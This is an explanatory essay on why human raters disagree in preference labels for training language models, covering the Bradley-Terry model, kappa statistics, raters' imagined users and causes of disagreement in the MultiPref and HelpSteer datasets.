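# Annotator disagreement and missing user context in preference labels

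## Preference labels, absent users and measures of agreement

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Developers then train it further to make its answers useful to people. Part of this training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two candidate responses, one of which a human rater has marked as better. Raters are mostly paid contractors and crowdworkers. Developers can often do without raters' opinions when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. No such check exists for whether a story is engaging. That example comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which released an open set of some 40,000 preference pairs.

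*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" as an example of a question whose best answer depends on how much the user already knows. Suppose raters compare two accurate responses to it, a long answer with headings and bullets (A) and a short plain paragraph (B), and 65 of 100 choose A. A pharmacology student who is revising would probably do better with A, and a parent reading on a phone with B. But the prompt contains no user context, meaning facts about the person asking and their situation, such as expertise, purpose and device, that affect which response serves them. A rater who needs these facts has to assume them, and so judges on behalf of an imagined user.

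The 35 votes for B may be errors. Or the raters may have answered different questions, because they pictured different users.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The whole process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs. Second, if several people judged the same outputs, the developers combine their votes, for instance by majority. Third, they use the result to train a reward model, which scores any response. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

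*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, minus any ties, which the team dropped. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it took a prompt and a response and produced one number instead of a next word. If a contractor had pictured a student as the user, or was tired, that was hidden context, which influenced the label but was not in the reward model's input.

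In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm trained the language model to give answers that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour at the start of the step. The raters' habits therefore influenced many answers that no rater read.

### What the Bradley-Terry formula assumes

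Votes are choices and rewards are numbers, so developers need a rule that connects them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The predicted chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. In training, the loss for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$. Each label therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, strongly if the model gave that result a low probability and hardly at all if it gave it a high one. With 65 votes for A and 35 for B, the pushes balance when A's predicted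 chance of winning is 0.65, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62.

On this account, the true gap is the same for everybody, and a vote for B is a random draw that went the other way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this as a formal assumption that a single reward function fits all prompts and all pairs, and lists differences between raters among the ways it fails. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) says that the model treats all raters as identical and every comparison as equally noisy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model, keeps the assumption, and so do several variants, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

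One fix gives each rater $u$ a reliability $\gamma_u$ and replaces the gap with $\gamma_u(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$. A careless rater gets a reliability near zero, so their votes count for less. This does little for a careful rater who chose B with the parent in the waiting room in mind. All raters still share the same two scores, so if those scores favor A, the model can only treat the vote for B as an error.

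A reward model can also predict votes very well without the assumption being true. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked the scores of their models at Anthropic against comparisons held back from training. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the share of correct predictions at each score gap followed the formula closely, so one can read a gap of 0.62 as "about 65% of raters like these would choose A". The fit would be the same whether each rater had a 65% chance of choosing A, or 65% of them were certain of A and 35% certain of B.

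Many datasets do not even show how annotators split. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor to save money. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) that when a comparison has several labels, developers commonly keep only the majority choice, so a 65–35 vote looks the same as a unanimous one in training.

### What a rater sees

According to Malaviya and colleagues, evaluators in a standard evaluation see only the query and two responses. Labelling for training is much the same. Under the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), raters see one research question above two side-by-side reports and must pick the report that better meets the information need "expressed in" the question, with no ties allowed. At least three people judge each pair, and a majority vote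 is meant to resolve any remaining ambiguity.

Some prompts give raters more context. Wang and colleagues took theirs from logs of real chatbot conversations, where several earlier messages may make the user's level and purpose fairly plain. The guidelines still treat each conversation as self-contained, without reference to anything else the same user has said. The team also replaced the chatbot's earlier answers with text from other models, so a user's second message may be a reaction to something the rater never sees. They inspected about a hundred of these conversations and judged unnatural ones to be rare.

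Most of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that contractors could misread what those users intended. They add that contractors could not see the context in which a prompt or its answer would appear. At one stage they asked contractors to flag potentially harmful outputs, but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Choosing between a long and a short explanation of antibiotics requires similar speculation, though with less at stake.

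### Whose preference the instructions ask for

The models trained on the two 2022 datasets from OpenAI and Anthropic are long obsolete, but the datasets show that "preference" can refer to two quite different tasks.

OpenAI's contractors judged outputs for prompts written by strangers. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to do their best to infer what the user had wanted, to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and, while labelling training data, to put helpfulness to the user first. The published excerpt of their instructions comes from the final evaluations, where truthfulness and harmlessness took priority, so it doesn't show what contractors read while labelling training data. Under these evaluation instructions, answering the question a user "meant to ask" counted as helpful, but in borderline cases contractors were to ask which output they would rather receive themselves from a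 customer assistant. These two standards could conflict. A contractor with a biology degree, for example, could prefer a different output for themselves than the one they would choose for the user.

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves. At each turn of the conversation they saw two replies and picked one, and the detailed instructions had them ask whether the reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me". This is a first-party label, meaning a preference from the person who asked the question, so in principle the labeler doesn't have to imagine a user. But the workers did not always have a real need behind their questions. They were paid to hold conversations, and Bai and colleagues sent them suggestions, such as having the model rewrite a passage in another style. A worker who asks about antibiotics to fill a quota may know no better than an outsider how long the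 answer should be.

Later studies rely more on raters' own needs and preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants judged replies to real queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Some of them saw the same pairs again three days later and did not always make the same choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had no separate user for raters to consider. Its 3,603 raters in five countries were told to rely solely on their own opinion and personal preferences, so split votes in that dataset reflect differences in taste, more or less by design, rather than confusion about who was asking.

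Unclear instructions alone can make raters disagree. Coyne points out that a contractor told to check whether an output is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot know whether to apply company policy, the wider community's standards or a personal view, and suggests that this may partly explain why agreement in the field is so often low. The argument is plausible, but no measurements support it. It offers an explanation for disagreement other than raters imagining different users, since two raters could picture the same parent in the same waiting room and still disagree because one of them was applying the company's standards.

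### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that people agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. Suppose two raters each pick A half the time and agree on 65% of pairs. By chance, both would pick A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would pick B on another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.30. If they each picked A 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 65% agreement would be slightly below chance.

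For this reason, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) advises against reporting percentages. It recommends Cohen's kappa (the version above) for two raters. For more than two, it recommends Fleiss' kappa if everyone rates every item and Krippendorff's alpha if not. Preference datasets with graded scales often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more than one between two slight preferences in opposite directions.

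The early papers mostly give agreement as percentages. Ouyang and colleagues' training contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, on some 320 comparisons. If both sides picked each response half the time and there were no ties, those figures would correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.26. The lower figure could reflect researchers misjudging the user, since the crowdworkers had written the conversations, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had not selected its workers for agreement, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor. They also had crowdworkers review each other's conversations, and found that those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between replies was harder.

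High agreement figures also need careful reading, because they can be calculated after disagreements have been removed. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for data they had already filtered. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart, reasoning that such tasks were too subjective or that raters had missed something. Weighted kappas were much lower, at 0.27 and 0.39, in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, which retain their disagreements.

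Even a genuinely high kappa shows only that raters are consistent with each other. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish this reliability from validity, which is whether the label captures what it is meant to, and doubt that agreement means much for preference labels. If all hundred raters had pictured the pharmacology student, they would all have chosen A, but their agreement would not have served the parent any better.

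Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose every rater has the same user in mind and picks the better response 77% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two raters will then agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of pairs. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 77% of raters picture one user and 23% picture another who needs the other response. Two raters will again agree on about 65% of pairs. If the order of the responses is shuffled, kappa is about 0.3 in both cases. Researchers need more labels to tell the two cases apart, either from the same raters judging the same pairs again or from raters who know who is asking.

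## How guesses about the user can split a vote

A rater's idea of who is asking can be faint, perhaps just a sense that questions about antibiotics mostly come from students. As a model, the rater draws an imagined user $u$ from a guess $q(u \mid x)$, the probability of each kind of user given the prompt $x$, and then votes for whichever response seems better for that user. If $r(A,u)$ is the score of response A for user $u$, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula once the user is fixed, the pooled chance of a vote for A is

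$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_u q(u \mid x)\,\sigma\big(r(A,u) - r(B,u)\big)$$

This formula averages over imagined users. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, similarly average choices over hidden context, which they say can be the rater's identity, the rater's objective or momentary noise. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, average over types of people, each with its own reward function. The mathematics is the same whether $u$ stands for the rater's own type or for a user the rater imagines, so the formula is not evidence that raters imagine anyone.

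### The antibiotics example in numbers

Suppose answer A is long and has headings, and half the raters picture a student revising for an exam. They choose A with probability 0.9. The other half picture someone glancing at a phone and choose A with probability 0.1. A randomly chosen rater then votes for A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so two randomly chosen raters agree half the time.

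If both raters are told that the user is the student, they agree 82% of the time, because both choose A with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and both choose B with probability 0.1² = 0.01. They also agree 82% of the time when told that the user is the phone user, but then they usually choose B. If the prompts name the two users equally often, kappa rises from 0 to 0.64. Raters who flip coins agree half the time whether or not the prompt names the user. When it doesn't, a single vote from each rater can't distinguish coin flippers from raters who are guessing who the user is.

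With the same two probabilities, a 65–35 vote arises when about 69% of raters picture the student. Naming the user would then raise agreement from about 55% to 82%. In general, the gain in agreement is twice the variance, across imagined users, of the chance of choosing A, as long as the named users appear in the proportions that raters had guessed. In the half-and-half case, that variance is 0.16 and the gain is 32 points.

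Guesses about the user add no disagreement if all raters picture the same person, or if every kind of user would be equally likely to prefer A. If B contained a serious factual error, for example, both the student and the phone user would be better off with A, so raters' guesses about the user wouldn't split the vote. The hypothesis therefore predicts splits mainly when the prompt doesn't make clear who the user is and the two responses suit different users. Such splits would be only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a vague prompt also leaves more room for personal taste to affect the vote.

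### What the votes alone can reveal

Better statistics cannot rescue a plain vote count. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for anonymous votes in which raters must pick a side. They describe each pair by three numbers:

- $\mu$ is the average lean towards A, on a scale from −1 to 1. The chance of a vote for A is $(1+\mu)/2$, so a 65–35 split means $\mu = 0.3$.
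- $\tau$ is persistent disagreement, the variance between raters in how far each one leans towards A or B.
- $\alpha$ is the share of responses that would have been a tie, an abstention or a refusal if the interface had allowed it.

The votes determine $\mu$ but only limit the other two, to $\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$. For the 65–35 vote, $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 (every rater has a preference) to 0.7 (70 in 100 have none and split evenly because they have to choose). Even if $\alpha$ is 0, $\tau$ can be anything from 0 (every rater has the same mild lean towards A) to 0.91 (every rater is certain, but they disagree).

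Votes on several pairs provide a little more information. Shirali and colleagues note that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not itself a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 80% of raters picture the student and 20% the phone user, and add a still longer answer, C. Raters who picture the student prefer C to A, and A to B, with probability 0.9 each. Those who picture the phone user prefer the shorter answer in each pair with the same probability. The pooled votes then favor A over B by 74% to 26%, and C over A by the same margin. A single set of scores that fitted those two results would predict 89% for C over B, but the mixture produces only 79%. This shortfall would be evidence that raters do not all share one set of scores. But raters who liked long or short answers themselves would produce the same shortfall.

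Richer data help because, in the model that Saravanan and colleagues use, letting raters abstain reveals $\alpha$ and asking the same rater twice reveals $\tau$. Two different raters disagree more often than one rater disagrees with themselves, by exactly $\tau/2$. In the half-and-half antibiotics case, if each rater always pictures the same user, different raters disagree 50% of the time and a repeating rater changes sides 18% of the time, so $\tau$ is 0.64. Saravanan and colleagues checked the theory only on simulated votes, and their main simulation used 512 anonymous labels per pair, while real datasets often have between one and five. A large $\tau$ could also come from lasting values, a private scoring standard or a fixed idea of the task, and its value wouldn't distinguish between them.

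### Five explanations of a split vote

The table sets out what five explanations predict under four tests. These are predictions for pure cases, and any real dataset will mix them.

| Explanation | The same rater repeats the pair | The researcher names the user | The researcher knows who cast each vote | Raters give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or no settled preference | The choice often changes | Agreement stays low | Careless raters also do badly on easy pairs; otherwise there is no pattern | Reasons are vague or change between occasions |
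| Stable personal taste | The choice stays the same | Agreement stays low if raters keep voting for what they like | A rater's other votes help predict this one | Raters describe what they like themselves |
| Different imagined users | The choice stays the same only if the rater pictures the same user again | Agreement rises | This helps only if a rater tends to picture the same sort of user | Raters mention different people, such as a student or a busy parent |
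| Different readings of "helpful" | The choice stays the same | Agreement rises only if the user's situation makes one reading the obvious one | A rater's other votes help predict this one | Raters apply different standards to the same user |
| Forced choice between equally good responses | The choice often changes | Agreement stays low unless the user's needs break the tie | This reveals little, except habits such as picking the first response | Raters call the responses about equal, and choose a tie if they can |

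Stable taste and a personal interpretation of "helpful" are the hardest two to separate, because they give nearly the same results unless raters explain their choices. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can repeat their original choice when shown a pair again, so consistency checks miss the problem. Developers need to tell the two causes apart because personalised models might suit raters with different tastes, whereas raters who interpret the question differently need a clearer question.

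They also separate carelessness from what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but reply because someone asked. One rater in their data scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Missing user context seems unlikely to explain those scores. But a rater might have no settled preference on the antibiotics pair because the prompt does not say who is asking, so the first and third rows of the table can overlap.

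### How a retest can mislead

Retesting separates noise from real differences of view only if whatever lies behind a rater's choice stays the same between tests. Saravanan and colleagues assume that both of a rater's answers come from the same "stable latent type," which can include the rater's interpretation of the task.

A rater could easily picture the student on Monday and the phone user on Thursday. If the rater draws an imagined user afresh each time in the half-and-half example, the two votes match only 50% of the time, no more often than votes from two different raters. The estimate of $\tau$ is then zero and the rater seems to vote at random, even though each vote was a sensible judgement for the user the rater had in mind. If the rater returns to the same user half the time and otherwise draws afresh, the votes match 66% of the time.

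Ghafouri and colleagues partly cover this with their category of constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They suggest better elicitation for constructed preferences, but exclusion or downweighting for non-attitudes. A developer who sorted raters by retest scores alone could therefore throw away votes that better prompts would have made consistent.

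Inconsistent choices also don't prove that a rater imagined different users. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged replies to their own queries, and still preferred the same response only 68% of the time after three days. A more useful design would show raters the same pair twice and name the user both times. In the example, the rater who had been switching between users should then choose the same response 82% of the time, while the rater who flips a coin would stay at 50%.

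### How naming the user can mislead

Suppose the raters don't imagine a user. Half of them like long answers and choose A with probability 0.9, and the other half like short ones and choose A with probability 0.1. Two raters picked at random agree half the time. The researcher then adds a line saying the user is a student revising for an exam, and all the raters judge by what the student needs instead of their own taste. Each now chooses A with probability 0.9, and agreement rises to 82%.

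These are the same figures as before, from raters who never had different users in mind. Naming the user changed the question from "which do you prefer?" to "which would suit this person?", and the second question happens to have a more widely shared answer. A rise in agreement therefore shows that user context can reduce disagreement, but not that guesses about the user had caused it.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) made the two changes together. Its six annotators read a persona description above each coding prompt and were told to judge which response better served that persona. They recorded their choices and confidence but not their reasons, so it is impossible to tell from their answers whether, without the persona and instructions, they would have imagined a different user or followed their own taste.

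A fairer comparison would need a control group told to "judge for the person asking, not for yourself" but not told who that person is. If that instruction alone produced most of the gain in agreement, personal taste would be the better explanation. If agreement rose only when the prompt said who the user was, guesses about the user would be a more plausible explanation, although the extra detail might also have settled what "helpful" meant. Asking each rater separately which response they would want for themselves would also help.

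### Context that raters fill in for themselves

The idea that labelers fill in missing facts is older than preference training. Search engines have long relied on outside assessors who judge whether a page answers a query and have to guess what the searcher wanted. But the closest discussion of this idea comes from work on toxic comments.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature on why people disagree about whether an online comment is toxic. It sorts the reasons into differences among raters, problems with the comments, unclear task instructions and randomness. It lists "differences in inferred context" under unclear instructions. A rater who sees an angry comment on its own has to guess what came before it, so two raters can disagree even if both read the words correctly. One may find the comment acceptable because they take it to be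 a reply to somebody else's abuse, while another who imagines no provocation may call it toxic.

This is the imagined-user hypothesis, except that raters imagine a conversation instead of a user. The survey also offers a useful test by calling disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it remains. Splits caused by different imagined users should be reducible, at least if someone can find out who the user was. Splits caused by taste should persist, although naming a user may make raters put their taste aside. However, the taxonomy doesn't estimate how common each reason is, and its authors knew of no work on disagreement caused by variation in a single rater's judgments.

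Toxicity labels are also an imperfect guide to preference labels. In toxicity labeling, the missing conversation usually exists somewhere, and a platform could show it to raters. But the person who typed the antibiotics question may have left no other context for raters to see.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, make a broader criticism. Perspectivist researchers treat variation among labels as information, where the older practice was to average it away in search of one true answer. Fleisig and colleagues add that labelers rarely receive much context for their task, and that the assumptions they make in its absence may be an overlooked source of meaningful disagreement. They cite several results in support:

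- Judgements of hate speech changed when raters learned the author's probable race or language variety.
- People were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited, although the facts were the same.
- More detailed instructions raised agreement among people evaluating machine translation.
- In a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, over half wanted more context and over two-thirds thought that knowing a task's purpose would help.

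The dress-code result is especially relevant because the raters could see everything they needed to describe the outfit, and only the consequence they had in mind changed. A preference rater may similarly vote with a particular use of the answer in mind, such as homework or a worried decision about a child's prescription. But none of these studies compared two chatbot responses, so they make the hypothesis credible but don't show how much it explains.

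The perspectivist argument for keeping every vote applies when a minority vote comes from experience that other raters lack, since averaging that vote away would lose information. But if the vote comes from a guess about the user, it would be better to find out who the user is than to preserve everyone's guesses. Fleisig and colleagues allow for both cases, recognizing that some tasks are underspecified and that reasonable people who understand a task can still disagree.

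### Whose preference a rater should report

Whether a guess about the user is a mistake depends on the rater's job. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of that job, which the 2026 paper calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters stand in for the developers and should choose as the developers would. A suitable question for raters is "Which best fits company policy?" If raters picture different users, the developers have failed to say whom they are building for, which they could fix in the instructions. Coyne places InstructGPT under this account. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

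On the evidence account, a vote counts because it is evidence of something beyond the rater's own say-so, either an objective fact or what a community thinks. This can include facts about the person asking, such as what a parent in a waiting room can take in on a phone. The imagined-user model fits this account best. A vote based on the wrong user is then poor evidence about the actual user, however careful the rater was. Coyne's example is Anthropic's 2022 project, which mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

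When raters are treated as an authority, their votes count because they represent the public, much as a small legislature does. Their decision gives developers a reason to act even if no correct answer exists. These raters don't need to imagine the user and may reasonably vote on how they want chatbots in general to behave, so a 65–35 split is just the result of that vote.

Coyne argues that high agreement is a sensible check when raters are used for extension or as evidence about facts, but inappropriate when they are supposed to reflect a divided population. A kappa of 0.3 can therefore indicate a problem in one project and accurately describe public opinion in another.

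Coyne leans towards extension for matters of style, because there is no objective answer and the developers are entitled to decide how their product talks. That seems right for a choice between an excited and a neutral tone. It is less convincing for the antibiotics pair, because a format that suits the student may not work for the parent, and the developers do not know which of them is asking.

Raters may also try to teach the model, even though nobody asked them to. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes earlier findings that people often adjust their labels when they think the labels will shape a learning system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. A rater might choose the short answer because they think chatbots ramble too much, without considering the student or the parent. In the table, this vote would probably look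 like stable taste unless the rater explained it.

### Asking raters whom they had in mind

No published study appears to have asked preference raters whom they pictured as the user while they voted. Coyne calls for interviews about the experience of annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend one way to detect differing interpretations, cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question.

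The nearest evidence comes from *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026), which studied what language models assume about users. For each of 90 prompts, models listed ten likely descriptions of the person writing, in order of probability. Human annotators then picked the best of the first, fifth and tenth. They chose the first more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant for only two models. So annotators often preferred a description that the model had ranked lower. This may be because one message fits several quite different authors, or because the models ranked the descriptions badly. The annotators chose among descriptions written by the models and did not compare responses.

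Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect objective information more often when they ask an AI a question than when they ask another person the same question. So a preference rater who imagines the user also imagines what the user wants from the reply. A rater who reads a message about a quarrel as if a friend had sent it may favor the comforting reply, while one who reads it as a request to an AI may favor the blunt one.

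A direct study would not be difficult. Researchers could ask raters to describe who they think wrote the prompt, then test whether raters with similar descriptions agreed more often than others. The timing of the question would matter, because a rater asked after voting may make up a user, such as a student, to justify preferring a response with headings, and a rater asked beforehand may picture a user they would not otherwise have imagined. Asking some raters before the vote, some after it and some not at all would show how much the question changed the votes.

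## What raters disagree about in preference datasets

Researchers can study disagreement without interviewing raters by comparing the responses they disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues did this for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They concluded that most of the disagreement came from "individual predilections" rather than annotator errors. A predilection could be the rater's own taste or a view about what the person asking needs.

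### Two datasets with their disagreements restored

Four raters judged each of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two had a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. Each rater could call a tie, or pick a response and say whether it was slightly or significantly better.

HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters for each. The raters scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues worked out preferences from the scores. A one-point gap counted as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

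A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. This fits the low weighted kappas mentioned earlier, 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

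Raters can diverge on a pair even when most would choose the same response. Suppose nine in ten raters would choose A and the tenth would choose B. Four raters picked at random will disagree 34% of the time, and three will disagree 27% of the time. The difference between 39% and 24% may partly reflect the number of raters.

Raters also differ in how readily they use the stronger labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one vendor mostly said that a response was "better", while those from another gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained raters differently, though the prompts also differed in difficulty.

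The public version of HelpSteer2 is poorly suited to studying disagreement. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three raters per response and added two more if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. They then removed about 10% of samples by filtering the scores much as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The vendor also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. In all, the release excludes about half of the annotations.

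The kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because of this filtering and partly because the team clarified its guidelines, including how to judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. The filtering could easily have removed annotations from raters who pictured an unusual but plausible user, along with those from careless raters. Zhang and colleagues put the excluded annotations back.

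### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs, not of all pairs.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server; the other shows a command prompt and waits. | 20% | 22% |
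| Verbosity | The user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53. | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two responses compare regional styles of hot pot, one in a numbered list and one under headings. | 20% | 32% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ in how much physics they assume. | 10% | 10% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two responses give a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". | 14% | 22% |
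| Safety | The user asks about physically disciplining a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other suggests ways to do it. | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | The user types a garbled sum. One response says it cannot be evaluated and the other offers an interpretation. | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | The user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses. | 5% | 4% |
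| Two ways of refusing | Two responses object in different ways to a loaded question about an ethnic group. | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | The user asks how to find a generator of a group in number theory. One response names a method for finding primes. | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to more than 160% because a pair can have several causes; a longer answer, for instance, often has more headings too. The four rows about safety, capabilities and refusals also seem to include some pairs twice, once by the reason for refusing and once by what the two responses did. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals are so much more common there.

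The figures are smaller as shares of all pairs. Underspecified tasks contributed to a split in about 8% of MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs, complexity in 4% and 2%, and verbosity in 15% and 11%. These are rough estimates, since a figure of 20% from 100 pairs has a margin of error of about eight points.

### Which causes point to the user

Complexity is the category closest to the imagined-user hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues define it as disagreement over responses that assume different levels of expertise and suit users with "different backgrounds and goals". The antibiotics question would fit this category. Their own example fits less clearly, because the user says they overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and aren't sure what it means. Raters therefore knew they were judging for a beginner, and may have disagreed only about which explanation a beginner would follow.

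Raters also lack information about the user when a task is underspecified. Someone practising database queries would want the response with the command prompt, while someone looking for role-play might enjoy the other, and only the user can say which they meant. But a rater can interpret the request without picturing a particular user, so raters may be disagreeing about what the words mean.

Disagreements about verbosity and format are harder to interpret. A rater might choose the 53-word response about necklaces because they like short answers, or because they pictured the user standing in a jewellery shop with a phone. Zhang and colleagues put verbosity and format under response style, where they say individual taste is the main influence. Reading the responses cannot establish that, because both raters would make the same choice.

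If only complexity and underspecification count, the hypothesis could explain at most 30% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and less if the two categories overlap. If verbosity and format also count, the upper limit rises to 88% in MultiPref and to every diverging pair in HelpSteer2. The true share could be well below these limits, even close to zero.

The cause labels are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the raters why they had voted as they did. Instead, three of the authors, who had designed the categories together, assigned causes to another 50 pairs from each dataset to check the taxonomy. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. A measure that gave partial credit for overlapping sets yielded 0.68 and 0.62.

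A bigger problem is that the search for causes covered only pairs on which raters disagreed. Many pairs of chatbot responses differ in length. If 40% of the pairs on which raters agreed also contained one long and one short response, length would be a poor explanation for the disagreement. Applying the same categories to those pairs would have shown which differences were more common when raters disagreed.

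The taxonomy also has no category for missing context, so Zhang and colleagues would have had to classify disagreements caused by not knowing the user under complexity, verbosity or another cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes an earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues for offensive-language labels, which lists "missing information" separately from ambiguity, subjectivity and sloppy annotation. Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the most common cause.

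### What raters' scores and reasons add

MultiPref's raters also said which response was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used those scores to test where the disagreement arises. Under their rule, a response wins if it is better on at least one of the three criteria and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall vote in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%) when it was applied to that rater's own scores, and in 780 cases (28.8%) when it was applied to the average scores of the other three raters. Using one other rater's scores gave a similar gap, so averaging does not explain it.

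Raters rarely voted against their own scores, but they often disagreed about which response was more helpful or truthful. They may have had different users in mind, but they may also have understood "helpful" differently or missed a factual error. Some may have picked a favourite first and filled in the scores to match. The comparison leaves out cases in which a rater's scores favoured different responses on different criteria, so it reveals little about how raters weigh the criteria against each other.

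Raters of fiction seem to weigh criteria differently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators agreed unanimously when one text was clearly better, but they often split on closer pairs because they valued different qualities, such as narrative clarity or emotional immediacy. For six of the seven, judgements of a single quality matched overall preferences with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, far above what random answers would produce. These differences look like personal taste. A person judging a story can react as its reader and has less need to imagine how somebody else would react.

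HelpSteer2's raters also scored each response's verbosity, which the guidelines defined relative to "what a user is expecting". The initial kappa was only 0.342, compared with 0.465 for helpfulness. Raters therefore disagreed about how verbose a response was, which is a separate question from whether verbosity was a fault. They may have had different ideas of what the user expected, or just used the five-point scale differently.

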